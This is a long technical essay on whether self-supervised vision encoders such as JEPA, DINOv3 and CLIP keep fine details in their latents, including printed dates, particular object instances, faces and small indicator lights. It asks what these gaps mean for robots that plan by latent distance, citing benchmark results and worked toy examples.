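The masks that gave the best object-category accuracy also tended to leave less pixel detail in the latents. Across the eight mask shapes, the amount of large-scale structure that a mask hid had a rank correlation of +0.71 with category accuracy and −0.90 with how well a probe could recover a coarse copy of each patch. Xie and Alanwar didn't test text, but letters are made of this kind of fine detail, so masks that improve category accuracy may make text harder to read from the latents.

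The advantage of block masks over random masks depended on whether the encoder could change its own targets. Block masks scored 19 points higher when the targets came from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, but only 1.5 points higher when they came from a fixed encoder. This suggests that a slowly updated copy can still drift toward targets that are easy to predict.

The video models V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 hide blocks that stay in the same place throughout a clip. If the camera and carton are still, a date behind a block is missing from every frame, so the model can't copy it from another frame. If the carton moves, the date may slide out from behind the block and into the context. Hiding whole frames would let the model copy the date from a neighbouring frame, but when Xie and Alanwar tested whole-frame masking on a small model of the V-JEPA type, it produced the worst features for recognising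 actions of any mask they tested.

V-JEPA 2's second training stage predicts the next frame of robot video, where a date in view is fully predictable. But the encoder is frozen by then, so this stage can't teach it to represent the date.

LeWorldModel trains its encoder on next-frame prediction from the start, which is better for text. A printed date stays the same within a clip but differs between clips, and JEPAs readily kept backgrounds with this property in the moving-dot experiments of Sobal and colleagues. The date still competes with everything else that stays constant, including the fridge shelf, the carton's colour and the wallpaper, and nearly all of that covers more of the frame.

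### Encoders that learned text without captions

Many encoders that read text in images well learned from captions. CLIP, the best-known example, learns to match web images with the text that accompanied them. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the captions are necessary. They trained encoders on two billion web images without captions, using the recipe of DINOv2, a crop-matching encoder, and trained CLIP encoders on the same images with captions. They then connected each frozen encoder to a language model, trained the language model to use the encoder's output, and asked it questions about charts, documents and photographs containing text.

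They also used a small AI model to select images with text in them, and trained further encoders on those alone. All the encoders below have about two billion weights and processed two billion images in total, with repeats where the collection was smaller:

| Encoder | Charts | Character recognition (OCRBench) | Text in photographs | Documents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images with captions | 32.8 | 32.9 | 52.6 | 26.0 | 36.1 |
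| Image-only, all images | 23.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 19.0 | 26.8 |
| Image-only, the 50.3% with any text | 31.4 | 27.3 | 51.3 | 23.0 | 33.2 |
| Image-only, the 1.3% with charts, tables or documents | 47.5 | 29.4 | 52.8 | 32.0 | 40.4 |

The encoder trained only on charts, tables and documents beat CLIP on average, mostly because of its score on charts. CLIP remained ahead on OCRBench, the broadest test of character recognition. Captions are therefore not essential for learning to represent text, though they might still help if both encoders were trained on the same text-rich images. Fan and colleagues didn't retrain CLIP on the filtered images.

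Crop matching may explain why the choice of images matters so much, though this experiment didn't test this. An encoder can tell two street scenes apart by their buildings, cars and light, without using any text. Two pages of accounts look much the same except for the numbers, so an encoder trained to tell them apart should be more likely to keep the numbers.

Fan and colleagues also raised the average score of the largest image-only encoder from 39.4 to 55.1 by adapting it from images 224 pixels wide to images 518 pixels wide. At the larger size, the date on the carton would be 23 pixels tall instead of 10.

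*DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model is far better than DINOv2 at classifying street signs, logos and products, where recognising characters helps. The model still trails a language-supervised encoder by a large margin.

### Word meaning from images alone

The two largest DINOv3 encoders have nonetheless learned something about what words mean. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) pasted each of 1,561 words, names and invented words onto the same 96 photographs. For each photograph, they subtracted the latent of a copy with scrambled lettering from the latent of the copy with the intact word, then averaged the differences to get one vector per word. They then checked which words had similar vectors.

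In both encoders, the ten words nearest a country's name included its capital for 60 percent of countries, compared with 55 percent in a CLIP encoder. The printed words "Germany" and "Berlin" look nothing alike, so an encoder that places them together must have learned to recognise both. In the DINOv2 encoders the figure was at most 2 percent, about the same as in an untrained network. The smallest of Fan and colleagues' image-only encoders that was tested has a billion weights but scored zero, so size alone doesn't produce this ability. DINOv3's training images came mainly from public Instagram posts, where related words may often appear together, but Gjølbye and colleagues leave the source of the ability open.

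This is good evidence that an encoder can learn about text without captions, but it doesn't test whether an encoder can read dates. Each word vector is an average over 96 photographs, while a robot may get a single look at the carton. With four photographs per word, the smaller encoder placed a word's synonym among its ten nearest words about 2 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent with all 96.

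Text that looks similar can also be a problem. In about 60 percent of the relevant tests, the ten nearest words included one that differed by a single letter, such as "touch" for "torch". 14 March and 24 March look alike and mean similar things, so an encoder could represent both dates and still place them very close together. A planner might then prefer the wrong carton in the right place, as it did with the faintly recorded jar label.

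### How well I-JEPA reads

These results don't carry over to masked prediction, because crop matching often leaves the same text in both views and I-JEPA's masks never do. Fan and colleagues did test the released I-JEPA encoder, and it scored only 4.0 on OCRBench. Its training images may explain this low score as well as its training objective does, since I-JEPA learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects with comparatively little text. When Fan and colleagues trained crop-matching encoders on a smaller version of ImageNet, those encoders scored between 4.4 and 4.9. MAE, a reconstruction method, scored 5.5 when trained on the same data.

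A larger comparison found a similar result. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) connected 70 encoders to each of three small language models. On questions about text in photographs, I-JEPA scored between 8.9 and 9.9, while the best language-supervised encoder scored 50.3. But the largest DINOv2 encoder scored only 10.0 to 10.7, so I-JEPA was not much worse than other encoders trained without language.

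Scores of this kind also depend heavily on the language model. On the same benchmark, I-JEPA scored 43.0 in Fan and colleagues' tests and less than 10 in Yang and colleagues' tests. One version of SigLIP 2, a language-supervised encoder, scored 45.5 with one of Yang and colleagues' language models and about 12 with each of the other two. All three tests used the same frozen encoder, so a loss of text in the encoder can't explain the low scores.

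*V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) found the same problem with speed. The task was to tell whether one clip played faster than, slower than or at the same rate as another. A linear probe on frozen V-JEPA features got 86.7 percent right, but a language model connected to the same encoder got 33.7 percent, which is about chance. When its training included added questions that could be answered only by attending to changes in the video, the language model got 92.8 percent right. A low score on reading questions may likewise mean that the language model never learned to use the text in the latent.

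### A direct test on handwriting

Training a small reader on top of a frozen encoder gives more direct evidence. In *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026) adapted the I-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 objectives to single lines of handwriting. They trained encoders from scratch, so their results are about the objectives, not the released models. Every method used the same encoder size and the same data, in five languages.

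They measured the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or extra characters as a share of the correct text. One reader could combine evidence along the whole line, while a simpler linear reader had to identify characters from the latent at each position. The table compares the two JEPA objectives with MAE and SimMIM, which reconstruct pixels. The figures for synthetic handwriting come from subtracting the changes that Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza report between the two kinds of training data:

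| Objective | Error after training on synthetic handwriting | Error after training on real handwriting | Error after real handwriting, linear reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 8.4% | 5.5% | 11.2% |
| SimMIM | 12.5% | 8.7% | 19.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 8.7% | 10.6% | 37.2% |
| I-JEPA | 10.1% | 14.7% | 53.7% |

After training on real handwriting, both reconstruction methods beat both JEPA objectives. The difference was much larger with the linear reader, so the JEPA latents held a lot of information about the text in a form that was hard to extract. This would matter for planning, because a planner has no trained reader to combine evidence along a line of text.

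Even a modest error rate is serious for a date because every digit has to be right. If errors were independent, a reader that misread 5.5 percent of digits would get all six digits of a date right 71 percent of the time, and one that misread 10.6 percent would do so 51 percent of the time. Printed digits are easier to read than old handwriting, so a real date reader should do better, but its chance of error would still grow with each digit it has to read.

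Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza conclude that reconstruction is the right approach for handwriting and that JEPA methods discard the strokes a reader needs. The synthetic results weaken this conclusion. With 12.5 million synthetic lines, the V-JEPA 2 objective came within 0.3 points of MAE, and both JEPA objectives beat SimMIM. The real collections were much smaller, so the JEPA objectives may have needed more data. The experiment also trained each method only once, so small differences are hard to interpret.

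Their explanation for MAE's success is more convincing. Balestriero and LeCun had found that the parts of a photograph that vary most are of little use for recognizing what it shows. In a line of handwriting, though, almost all the variation comes from the ink, which the reader needs. The text stayed legible when Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza kept only the components that vary most, but not when they kept only those that vary least.

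The same explanation limits what we can conclude about the fridge photograph from the experiment. The date covers 0.8 percent of the photograph, so it contributes little to the variation in pixels, and reconstruction may neglect it too. The photograph also gives a JEPA much more to represent besides the text. An encoder that ignored the ink in a line of handwriting would have little left to distinguish one line from another. In the fridge photograph, it could ignore the date and still produce varied latents by representing the shelves, bottles and light.

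### A detail hidden in training but visible in use

Details can matter even when the context can't predict them, and text is a clear example. A covered date on a carton is hard to guess, but it may affect whether somebody is ill tomorrow. A die roll is another example, but no camera can see its result before the throw, whereas the date is already on the carton and is uncertain in masked prediction only because the training method covered it.

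The date is visible when the robot opens the fridge, but the robot uses an encoder that was trained while the date was often hidden. If the encoder learned to ignore digits because it couldn't predict them, it will also ignore them when they are in plain view. Xing and colleagues' argument for a loss tied to observations is strong here.

Encoders trained without language can retain written text. Crop matching on text-rich images kept enough of it to rival CLIP, and JEPA objectives kept much of it when the images contained only text. It is unknown whether a JEPA trained on ordinary video keeps small print that appears among larger objects. There seems to be no published reading test of the released V-JEPA 2 encoder, and Kim and colleagues' benchmarks for its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, mostly cover motion and time.

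The fridge example would be easy to test. Someone could photograph a carton many times, changing only the date printed on it, and train a probe to predict the date from the frozen latents. They could then compare how far the latent moves when the date changes from 14 to 24 March and when the carton shifts by a centimetre. If the probe succeeds but the date change moves the latent much less, the latents encode the date, but a planner that uses latent distance will still pick the wrong carton. Until somebody runs that test, a robot that handles food would be safer with a separate text reader.

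## Which object or person is meant

A robot with a separate text reader can check the date on a milk carton, but most things in a house have no text that identifies them. If a person gives a robot a photo of a blue mug on a shelf, they may want that particular mug, any mug from the same set, or just something to drink from. The photo would look the same in each case.

A category is a kind of thing, such as mugs, and an instance is one particular member. *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026) defines instance search as finding pictures of the same physical object, not of other objects from its category. A photo is often enough to specify an instance. *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (2022) points out that a picture of a couch distinguishes it from the couches in other rooms. But a photo can't show whether the goal requires that particular instance. If any mug will do, a robot that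 looks only for the one in the picture may take it out of a running dishwasher when there are clean mugs on the shelf.

### A lookalike in the right place

*PInVerify* (Jiang, 2026) describes a robot that has to fetch a blue mug with white flowers. If it stops at a blue mug with white stripes, a navigation test that only measures arrival can still count this as a success.

A planner that relies on latent distance can make the same mistake, even if its encoder records the pattern. Suppose the goal photo shows the flowered mug at a marked spot on a shelf. The encoder's three numbers are the object's distance from the left end of the shelf in units of 10 centimetres, the kind of object (0 for a mug, 2 for a glass) and the pattern (0 for flowers, 0.3 for stripes). The goal latent is (4, 0, 0).

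| Plan | Predicted latent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flowered mug, 4 cm off the spot | (4.4, 0, 0) | 0.16 |
| Striped mug, exactly on the spot | (4, 0, 0.3) | 0.09 |
| Flowered glass, exactly on the spot | (4, 2, 0) | 4 |

The planner brings the striped mug. It would choose the flowered one only if the robot could place it within 3 centimetres of the spot. As with the faintly recorded jar label, the pattern is in the latent but has too little influence on the distance.

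With real encoders, the latent also depends on how much of the picture the object fills. Meivar, Kedem and colleagues measured this in *Beyond Resolution* (2026). They took pictures of 3,021 objects, pasted each one pixel for pixel onto grey canvases of increasing size, and encoded the results with DINOv3. The object filled the smallest canvas and covered about 1/36 of the largest. The two latents had an average cosine similarity of only 0.77, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. For latents scaled to a length of 1,

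squared distance = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity

so the squared distance between an object and itself was 0.46. From that number alone, a planner couldn't tell whether the robot had brought the wrong mug or the right one just looked smaller. The experiment used a single latent for the whole picture. DINO-WM plans with a separate latent for each patch, so the figure may not apply to it.

The robot's arm can also outweigh the object. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) examined nine object tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In all nine, the whole-image latent distance gave far more weight to the arm than to the object, and it favored matching the arm's pose over completing the task. If a whole mug counts for much less than the arm, the flowers on it will count for very little. The latents still contained enough information about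 the object to plan short steps. When the planner aimed at a demonstration frame 20 steps ahead, it solved 65 of 72 episodes that it had never solved when aiming at the final goal image.

### Unpredictable once, then constant

Suppose a cupboard holds eight different mugs and somebody is about to take one out. A video of the closed cupboard leaves log₂ 8, or 3, bits of uncertainty about which mug will appear. Once the mug is in view, that uncertainty is gone. It will still be the same mug next week, whereas a die keeps its result only until the next throw. Next-frame prediction therefore puts little pressure on an encoder to drop the mug's identity.

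An object's identity also helps to predict what it will look like. If the near side of a mug has flowers, the far side probably does too, so a model that keeps the pattern can better predict what appears when the mug turns. This also helps with masked prediction, because when a mask hides half the mug, the visible half reveals most of the pattern. By contrast, one digit of an expiry date reveals little about the next.

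These advantages shrink as instances become more alike. If all eight mugs come from one set and yours has a chip in the rim, nothing else about the mug predicts the chip. The chip may be as small as a printed digit, and an encoder that leaves it out can still predict almost everything about the mug.

Crop matching favors identity more directly, because two crops of one photo often show the same instance. *DINOv3* notes that this family of methods became popular with instance classification, which treats each training image as its own class. Captions favor identity less, because thousands of different mugs fit the caption "blue mug".

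None of these methods deliberately pairs a picture of a mug with one of the same mug taken days later, in another room and different lighting. The mug's latent can therefore stay constant through a clip and still differ considerably between the two pictures. Tests of instance recognition measure whether this happens.

### How well encoders recognize instances

In a typical test, an experimenter encodes a query picture, ranks a large collection of other pictures by how similar their latents are to the query's, and checks where pictures of the same object appear. Average precision summarizes the ranking. If a collection has two correct pictures and they rank first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth, so the average precision is 0.75, usually written as 75. A perfect ranking scores 100.

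*DINOv3* compares encoders on landmarks in Oxford and Paris, artworks from the Metropolitan Museum, and street views of Amsterdam matched to archive photographs. The scores are average precision or a close variant of it:

| Encoder | Training | Oxford, hard | Paris, hard | Museum artworks | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images only | 60.7 | 87.1 | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 58.2 | 84.6 | 44.6 | 48.9 |
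| Fan and colleagues' largest image-only encoder | Images only | 31.2 | 80.3 | 35.2 | 30.6 |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 32.7 | 68.9 | 10.6 | 23.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 25.1 | 60.9 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

The caption-trained encoders classify photographs by category about as well as DINOv3, but they do much worse on all four tests. This gap may be partly due to the captions, but the third row shows that the choice of images also matters. Fan and colleagues trained an encoder on ordinary web images using DINOv2's recipe, and it scored slightly below one of the caption-trained encoders on the hard Oxford test.

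SigLIP 2, a caption-trained encoder, did best on a broader benchmark. For *ILIAS*, Kordopatis-Zilos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,000 objects, including toys, products, artworks and buildings, and mixed the pictures with 100 million others. Those others had been collected by 2014, and the objects first appeared later, so none of the others could show the same object. SigLIP 2 had an average precision of 20.8, compared with 15.3 for DINOv2. An extra layer trained on labeled instances raised SigLIP 2's score to 31.3, the best result for a single latent per image, but didn't help DINOv2.

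Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. DINOv2's training images included collections of landmarks and artworks, and it beat an earlier SigLIP encoder on buildings and sculptures while losing overall. The tests in *DINOv3* use only buildings, streets and art. Later results suggest that an encoder trained without captions can also do well on other objects. Meivar and colleagues report 26.5 for DINOv3 on the same benchmark with no extra layer, higher than SigLIP 2's 20.8, though DINOv3 received larger images.

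For a JEPA, the most relevant entry in the ILIAS comparison is EVA, which learned to predict another encoder's latents for hidden patches. Its larger version scored only 4.7. This is a bad sign for masked latent prediction, but other factors could explain the score. EVA used smaller images than DINOv2, and its targets came from a caption-trained encoder, which may have already lost the details that identify a specific object.

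Even the best of these scores are low, partly because the objects are often small and surrounded by clutter. DINOv3 ranked a correct picture first for 55 percent of queries. When Meivar and colleagues used a detector to cut out likely objects from the 1,000 highest-ranked pictures and encoded each crop separately, the figure rose to 76 percent. Many of the failures therefore came from encoding a whole scene at once, not from an inability to recognize the object. Meivar and colleagues attribute at least 51 percent of the improvement to the object taking up more of the frame and the rest to removing its surroundings.

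In a controlled version of the experiment, Meivar and colleagues rendered each object at five distances against a plain background and tested twelve encoders. When the camera was 3.3 times as far away in one picture as in the other, the best encoder ranked the right object first only 12.6 percent of the time. For nine of the twelve encoders, more than 80 percent of the failures disappeared once the object filled the same share of both pictures, so lost resolution was only a minor cause.

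Household objects could be harder still. The ILIAS collectors looked for objects with unusual shapes, colors and textures, and avoided recent smartphones that look like plain black screens. A mug from a popular set would have been a poor choice for the benchmark, but a kitchen robot has to deal with such mugs.

### Finding one particular object

In navigation tests, an agent has to reach a target in an unfamiliar simulated home. The target may be given as a category ("a chair") or as a photo of one particular chair. Finding the chair in the photo seems harder, since most chairs in the home would be the wrong one. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2024) say in *Instance-aware Exploration-Verification-Exploitation for Instance ImageGoal Navigation* that the main difficulty is recognizing the target from other viewpoints while rejecting similar objects.

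The success rates don't show this difficulty. *MCNav* (2026) reports that an agent called UniGoal succeeded 60.2 percent of the time when given a photo of one object, 54.5 percent when given a category name and 20.2 percent when given a written description of one object. The photo and category tests use different versions of the homes and different episodes, so their rates are only roughly comparable. *AnyImageNav* (2026) reports a success rate of 82.6 percent for an agent built only for photo goals.

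These photos do well partly because they show the target where it stands, with the wallpaper, window and table around it, so the agent can recognize the place. The targets in UniGoal's tests also come from only six categories and never move. A person who has lost a wallet may have no photo of it, and any photo they do have was usually taken somewhere other than where the wallet is now.

For *Personalized Instance-based Navigation Toward User-Specific Objects in Realistic Environments* (2024), Barsellotti, Bigazzi and colleagues placed 338 movable objects, such as backpacks, mugs and teddy bears, in simulated homes. The agent had to find a particular object from three pictures of it on a neutral background, in a home that also contained up to six other objects of the same category. The best agent, which compared DINOv2 latents of image patches with those of the target, succeeded in 14.84 percent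 of episodes and stopped beside the wrong object of the same category in 26.15 percent.

The latents did carry some information about identity. The agent was wrong less than twice as often as it was right, whereas picking at random among seven backpacks would have made it wrong six times as often. But Barsellotti and colleagues note that it isn't easy to find a similarity threshold that separates one instance from another. When they removed the lookalikes, the success rate rose to 23.13 percent. Confusion between instances was therefore a substantial part of the problem, but the agent still failed about three times out of four without it.

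The same caution applies to tests with written goals. In *LangMap* (2026), an agent came within reach of its target for 69.9 percent of the broadest goals but 36.7 percent of goals that specified one instance. The agent never found the target in 48.9 percent of the failures on instance goals. It stopped in the wrong room or area, or at the wrong instance, in only 19.7 percent of them.

Jiang's benchmark leaves out the search. The agent already stands beside an object and has to decide whether it matches a written description. In a third of the 3,000 trials it does, in a third the object is a lookalike from the same category, and in a third it is something else entirely. An agent that always answered "no" would therefore be right 66.7 percent of the time. Thresholds on the similarity between image and text latents did only moderately better than that:

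| Method | Confirms the right object | Rejects a lookalike | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.9% | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 42.9% | 97.4% | 80.1% |
| Vision-language model, trained for the task | 74.5% | 83.9% | 85.6% |

A strict threshold rejects nearly every lookalike, but it also rejects the right object more than half the time. When Jiang also let an untrained vision-language model look from several sides, it rejected more lookalikes (96.5 percent, up from 91.8) but confirmed the right object less often (59.6 percent, down from 65.2), because each extra view was another chance for some feature to seem missing. Small objects were the hardest, with accuracy from several views at about 70 percent for wallets, watches and keys, compared with above 92 percent for backpacks and teddy bears.

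### Planners among lookalikes

These agents compare an object with a picture or a description and then walk towards it. A world-model planner has the harder task of keeping track of the right object while it predicts the results of its actions. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Models with Configurable Perception*, tested this in three simulated tasks: moving an agent between two rooms, pushing a T-shaped block, and moving a cube with a robot arm. They added as many as eight recolored lookalikes, which moved independently but in the same way as real targets. In the cube task, the lookalikes were whole copies of the arm and cube.

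The planners included LeWorldModel and a model built on a frozen DINOv2 encoder. With eight lookalikes in view, the planners kept an average of 42.0 percent of the success rate they had with none, although their training videos also contained eight. A model whose encoder received a description naming the target kept 83.8 percent. Shen and colleagues present this model as a version of LeCun's configurator, a module meant to prepare perception for the task at hand. When the description named a different object in the scene, the model's success rate fell from 67.8 to 31.6 percent, close to the 29.1 percent achieved with random actions.

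The problem began in the latents, before any planning. Without the description, linear probes for quantities such as the target's position became much less accurate as lookalikes appeared. Their average correlation fell by 0.497, compared with 0.005 with the description.

The experiment shows that a general-purpose latent with the capacity to represent one block may not have enough for nine, and that training with lookalikes doesn't fix this. It doesn't establish that the other encoders can't tell instances apart. The lookalikes had different colors, which are much easier to distinguish than two patterns of flowers. The other planners also had no description of the target, so they struggled partly because the encoder had no information about which of the nine moving blocks to represent well.

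### People

In LeCun's lecture hall example, no model can predict the faces in the rows that the camera hasn't reached yet, but those faces are what matters to somebody looking for a particular student.

Faces take up very little of a typical picture. Suppose a camera with a 60-degree field of view takes a 224-by-224-pixel picture of a person three metres away. At that distance the picture spans about 3.5 metres, so a face 15 centimetres wide and 20 tall covers about 10 by 13 pixels. That is less than one 16-by-16-pixel patch, and 0.25 percent of the picture. The person's clothes cover about 5 percent, or 20 times as much.

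Within one video, clothes usually identify a person as reliably as a face does, and they are easier to see from behind or far away. An encoder trained on short clips can therefore predict nearly as well if it encodes a resident's red cardigan but not their face. The next day, though, the resident may wear something else, or someone else may wear the cardigan. A care robot using this encoder to bring pills to the resident in a photo could then deliver them to the wrong person.

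Person re-identification is the task of finding the same person in pictures from different cameras. In *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only* (2022), Gu, Chang and colleagues trained a model on labeled pictures of people and penalized it for relying on clothing. On one standard test, its first match was right every time if people wore the same clothes in both pictures, but only about 55 percent of the time if they had changed.

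A self-supervised encoder is trained without labels that link images of the same person in different outfits, so recognizing someone who has changed clothes is probably at least as hard for it as for a model trained with those labels. DINOv3's strong results on instance recognition don't show whether it can do this, because those tests use images of buildings and artworks, whose surfaces stay the same for years.

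### Leaving identity out on purpose

Designers sometimes want an encoder to discard information about who a person is. If latents preserve faces, anyone with a collection of latents can search it for a particular person, and most people in web photos never agreed to that. Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues blurred or cropped out the faces and license plates in the pictures they collected for ILIAS. DINO-WM uses DINOv2 as its encoder, and DINOv2's developers blurred identifiable faces in its web images before training.

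Blurring faces has little effect on accuracy in ordinary recognition tests. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, published in 2022, Kaiyu Yang and colleagues blurred the faces in ImageNet and trained a range of classifiers on the blurred images. Overall accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. The learned features also transferred to four other tasks, including classifying facial attributes, as well as features learned from the unblurred images did.

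Blurring faces does little harm on ImageNet because few of its categories depend on who is in the picture. A dog is still recognizable when its owner's face is blurred. The test doesn't measure how much blurring would hurt a robot that has to find one resident among thirty, where the face may be the only reliable clue.

The transfer result also shows that blurring gives limited protection. If features trained on blurred pictures are just as useful for classifying real faces, the encoder can still represent them. Blurring faces also leaves clothes, hair and posture visible. Anyone who needs a guarantee that a system can't recognize people would have to test its latents for that ability, just as someone who needs it to recognize people would.

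An advantage of deliberate removal over accidental loss is that the designer knows what is missing. A company that has blurred every face can decide not to use the encoder for delivering medicine. If training has dropped faces because they are small or hard to predict, the company may not find out until medicine goes to the wrong person.

### Identity that only history settles

In every case so far, a better encoder could have helped, because the right object looked at least slightly different from the others. But two new glasses from the same box may look identical. If someone with a cold has drunk from the left glass, it matters a lot to the next person which glass is which.

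Let the identity X be "used" or "clean", with equal probability. If both glasses look the same from every angle, a picture of one of them leaves the probabilities where they were:

p(used | picture) = p(used) = ½

H(X | picture) = 1 bit

An encoder works only from the picture, so whatever its size or training, it can't reduce the uncertainty about which object a person means. Reconstruction doesn't help, because even a perfect copy of the pixels contains no more information than the original. A goal photo also can't show which of two glasses the person had in mind.

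Instance benchmarks avoid such cases by definition. Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues treat all indistinguishable objects as one class, so a picture of either glass would count as correct. This is sensible for a search engine, whose users want to see that product, but not for somebody who has to choose which glass to drink from.

Identical twins are a milder case of the problem. A mole or scar may distinguish them in a close photograph, but not when a face is 10 pixels wide. If only one twin is allergic to penicillin, a nurse relies on a name, a wristband or memory of who sat in which chair to tell them apart.

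The two glasses differ in their history. A robot that saw somebody drink from the left glass and has watched both since can still identify the used one. To do this, it has to carry the information from frame to frame, which is called tracking. A model that receives only a few recent frames can't tell which glass was used once those frames no longer include the drinking, unless it stores the fact elsewhere, for example in a part of the latent reserved for that glass.

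Encoders can help with tracking. In one test, *DINOv3* marked each object's outline in the first frame of a video and carried the marks forward by matching patches with similar latents. On DAVIS, a standard collection of videos, DINOv3 scored 83.3 out of 100 for the accuracy of areas and outlines, compared with 62.9 for SigLIP 2. On MOSE, which has more crowding and more hidden objects, DINOv3 scored 55.6. But similarity can't tell two identical glasses apart, so a tracker also has to use where each glass was a moment earlier.

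That information is easily lost when the glasses pass close to each other. Suppose the tracker mixes them up with probability e each time they cross. After n crossings it is right if it has made an even number of mistakes, which has the probability

p(right) = ½ + ½(1 − 2e)ⁿ

With a 5 percent chance of error at each crossing, the tracker is right 95 percent of the time after one crossing but only 67 percent of the time after ten. If the glasses cross behind a cereal box where the camera can't see them, and nothing suggests which glass came out on which side, e is ½ and the second term is zero. After that, the robot can't find out which glass is clean by watching them, however closely.

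## Small signs of condition, from indicator lights to lesions

Many conditions leave a visible sign, although a used glass may look exactly like a clean one. A red light on a stove shows that a burner is on, a hairline crack shows that a mug is damaged, and a pale spot on a lung scan may be an early cancer. These signs are often tiny in an image. A 4-by-4-pixel indicator light covers 0.03 percent of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, but a robot that misses it may put a plastic bowl on a hot burner.

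### Traffic lights and the length of a plan

In his 2022 position paper, LeCun points out that drivers can predict their car's path accurately for only a few seconds, because other cars, pedestrians and traffic lights affect it. If they ignore these details, they can still predict roughly when they will arrive. LeCun therefore proposes a stack of JEPAs in which the higher levels predict further ahead and in less detail.

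Suppose a driver passes 20 traffic lights on a trip, each red half the time, and waits anywhere from 0 to 60 seconds at a red light. The average wait is 15 seconds per light, or five minutes for the trip, and the total typically differs from this by about a minute and a half. Learning the colour of one light in advance changes the estimated arrival time by only 15 seconds. But when the car reaches that light, its colour determines whether the driver should brake.

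Predictability also depends on the time scale, as it did for Pendharkar's random bit. If a light changes at random every 30 seconds or so, its colour is fairly easy to predict one second ahead but almost impossible a minute ahead. Training on short steps therefore does little to make a model drop the light, and a driver needs short steps at a junction. Over the whole trip, the light is both unpredictable and unimportant. LeCun's argument works well here, provided the lowest level of the stack keeps the light.

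A hairline crack in a mug hardly matters for the next second, when the mug will look and move like any other, but it matters to someone who will pour boiling water into that mug every morning for a year. A model trained on short clips can predict the crack perfectly and still gain almost nothing from representing it. To learn what cracks lead to, the model would need recordings long enough to show mugs breaking.

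Driving tests don't necessarily show whether a model retains information about traffic lights. In *AD-E2E-JEPA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a world model that LeCun helped to develop. It picks one of 256 possible paths by comparing the predicted latent four seconds ahead with the latent of a goal image. On 12,146 scenes it scored 84.1 for driving quality, but 67.3 when the score included safety terms. The goal image was the human driver's actual view four seconds later. If the driver had stopped at a red light, the image showed the view from the stop line, so the planner could stop in the right place without any information about the light. The paper's main results give separate figures for obeying traffic lights only for systems trained to imitate human drivers. Those figures all lie between 99.7 and 99.9 percent, too close together to show which encoder represents lights better.

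### Two reasons a small sign can disappear

A model may lose a sign because the context doesn't determine it, as with Pendharkar's random bit. It may also lose a perfectly predictable sign if the sign contributes too little to the training loss.

A pixel loss gives almost no weight to a sign that covers 16 pixels. A JEPA has no fixed weight for each pixel, but size probably matters in a similar way. An untrained encoder's latent changes only slightly when a few pixels change, so a small sign is weakly encoded at first. Training puts little pressure on the encoder to strengthen it if larger features already provide the variation that the anti-collapse term requires.

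The two causes need different remedies. Zooming the camera in on the stove makes the indicator light larger, but no easier to predict before someone turns the knob. A wider view, which leaves the light small, may make it easier to predict by showing a hand reaching for the knob.

### A pushing task in which little moves

The best evidence for the second cause comes from SLIM, a task in which a disc has to reach a coloured zone or push a small object into one. Strohm and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's recipe succeeded in only 3 of 1,200 trials on SLIM, after succeeding 98 percent of the time with one large block. Randomness can't explain the failure, because the disc's next position follows from its present motion and the action, which the model receives.

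The task itself was feasible. A hand-written program with access to the true positions solved every scene in three of the four difficulty levels, and 28 percent of scenes in the hardest. Strohm and colleagues then examined the latents and found that the encoder had lost both the disc and the objects. They repaired the model with an additional training loss, and the same tests show the difference:

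| Test | Original model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Error in locating the disc, in pixels | 163 | 8.5 |
| Error in locating the objects, in pixels | 168 | 15.1 |
| Prediction error after ten steps, relative to true motion per step | 12.4 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| Sensitivity of the predicted latent to the action | 0.0004 | 0.56 to 0.61 |
| Correlation of the planner's cost with the true result, easiest level | −0.02 | 0.84 |

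The position errors are measured on a frame 512 pixels wide, where a probe that always guessed the average position would be off by about 165 pixels. The original latent was therefore useless for locating anything that moved. Its predictions were also no better than copying the current latent forward, which would score about 10 on the third test. For the fourth test, the researchers fed 32 random actions into the predictor and measured how much the predicted latents differed from one another, compared with how far they moved from the starting latent. The original model predicted almost the same future for every action, so the planner had no basis for choosing one.

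Strohm and colleagues next changed the scene to find out what caused the loss. They trained new models on each version, once per version:

| Scene | Share of the frame that changes per step | Success, original model | Success, repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.35% | 0.5% | 32.3% |
| Objects with twice the radius | 0.36% | 0% | 33.5% |
| Lighter objects, larger and faster disc | 1.10% | 10.0% | 55.8% |
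| Similar, with an even larger disc | 1.65% | 53.0% | 59.5% |

Doubling the radius gave each object four times the area but didn't help, because the disc still rarely hit anything. The original model began to succeed only when actions changed more of the frame. Strohm and colleagues conclude that success depends on how much of the frame responds to actions, not on the objects' size.

That conclusion is sound for objects that mostly lie still, but the experiment doesn't rule out size as a factor. In the last two scenes, the disc covered about four and eight times its original area, so its size and speed changed together. The share of the frame needed for success also differs between tasks. On the task with one large block, 0.57 percent was enough for 98 percent success, while 1.10 percent gave only 10 percent success here.

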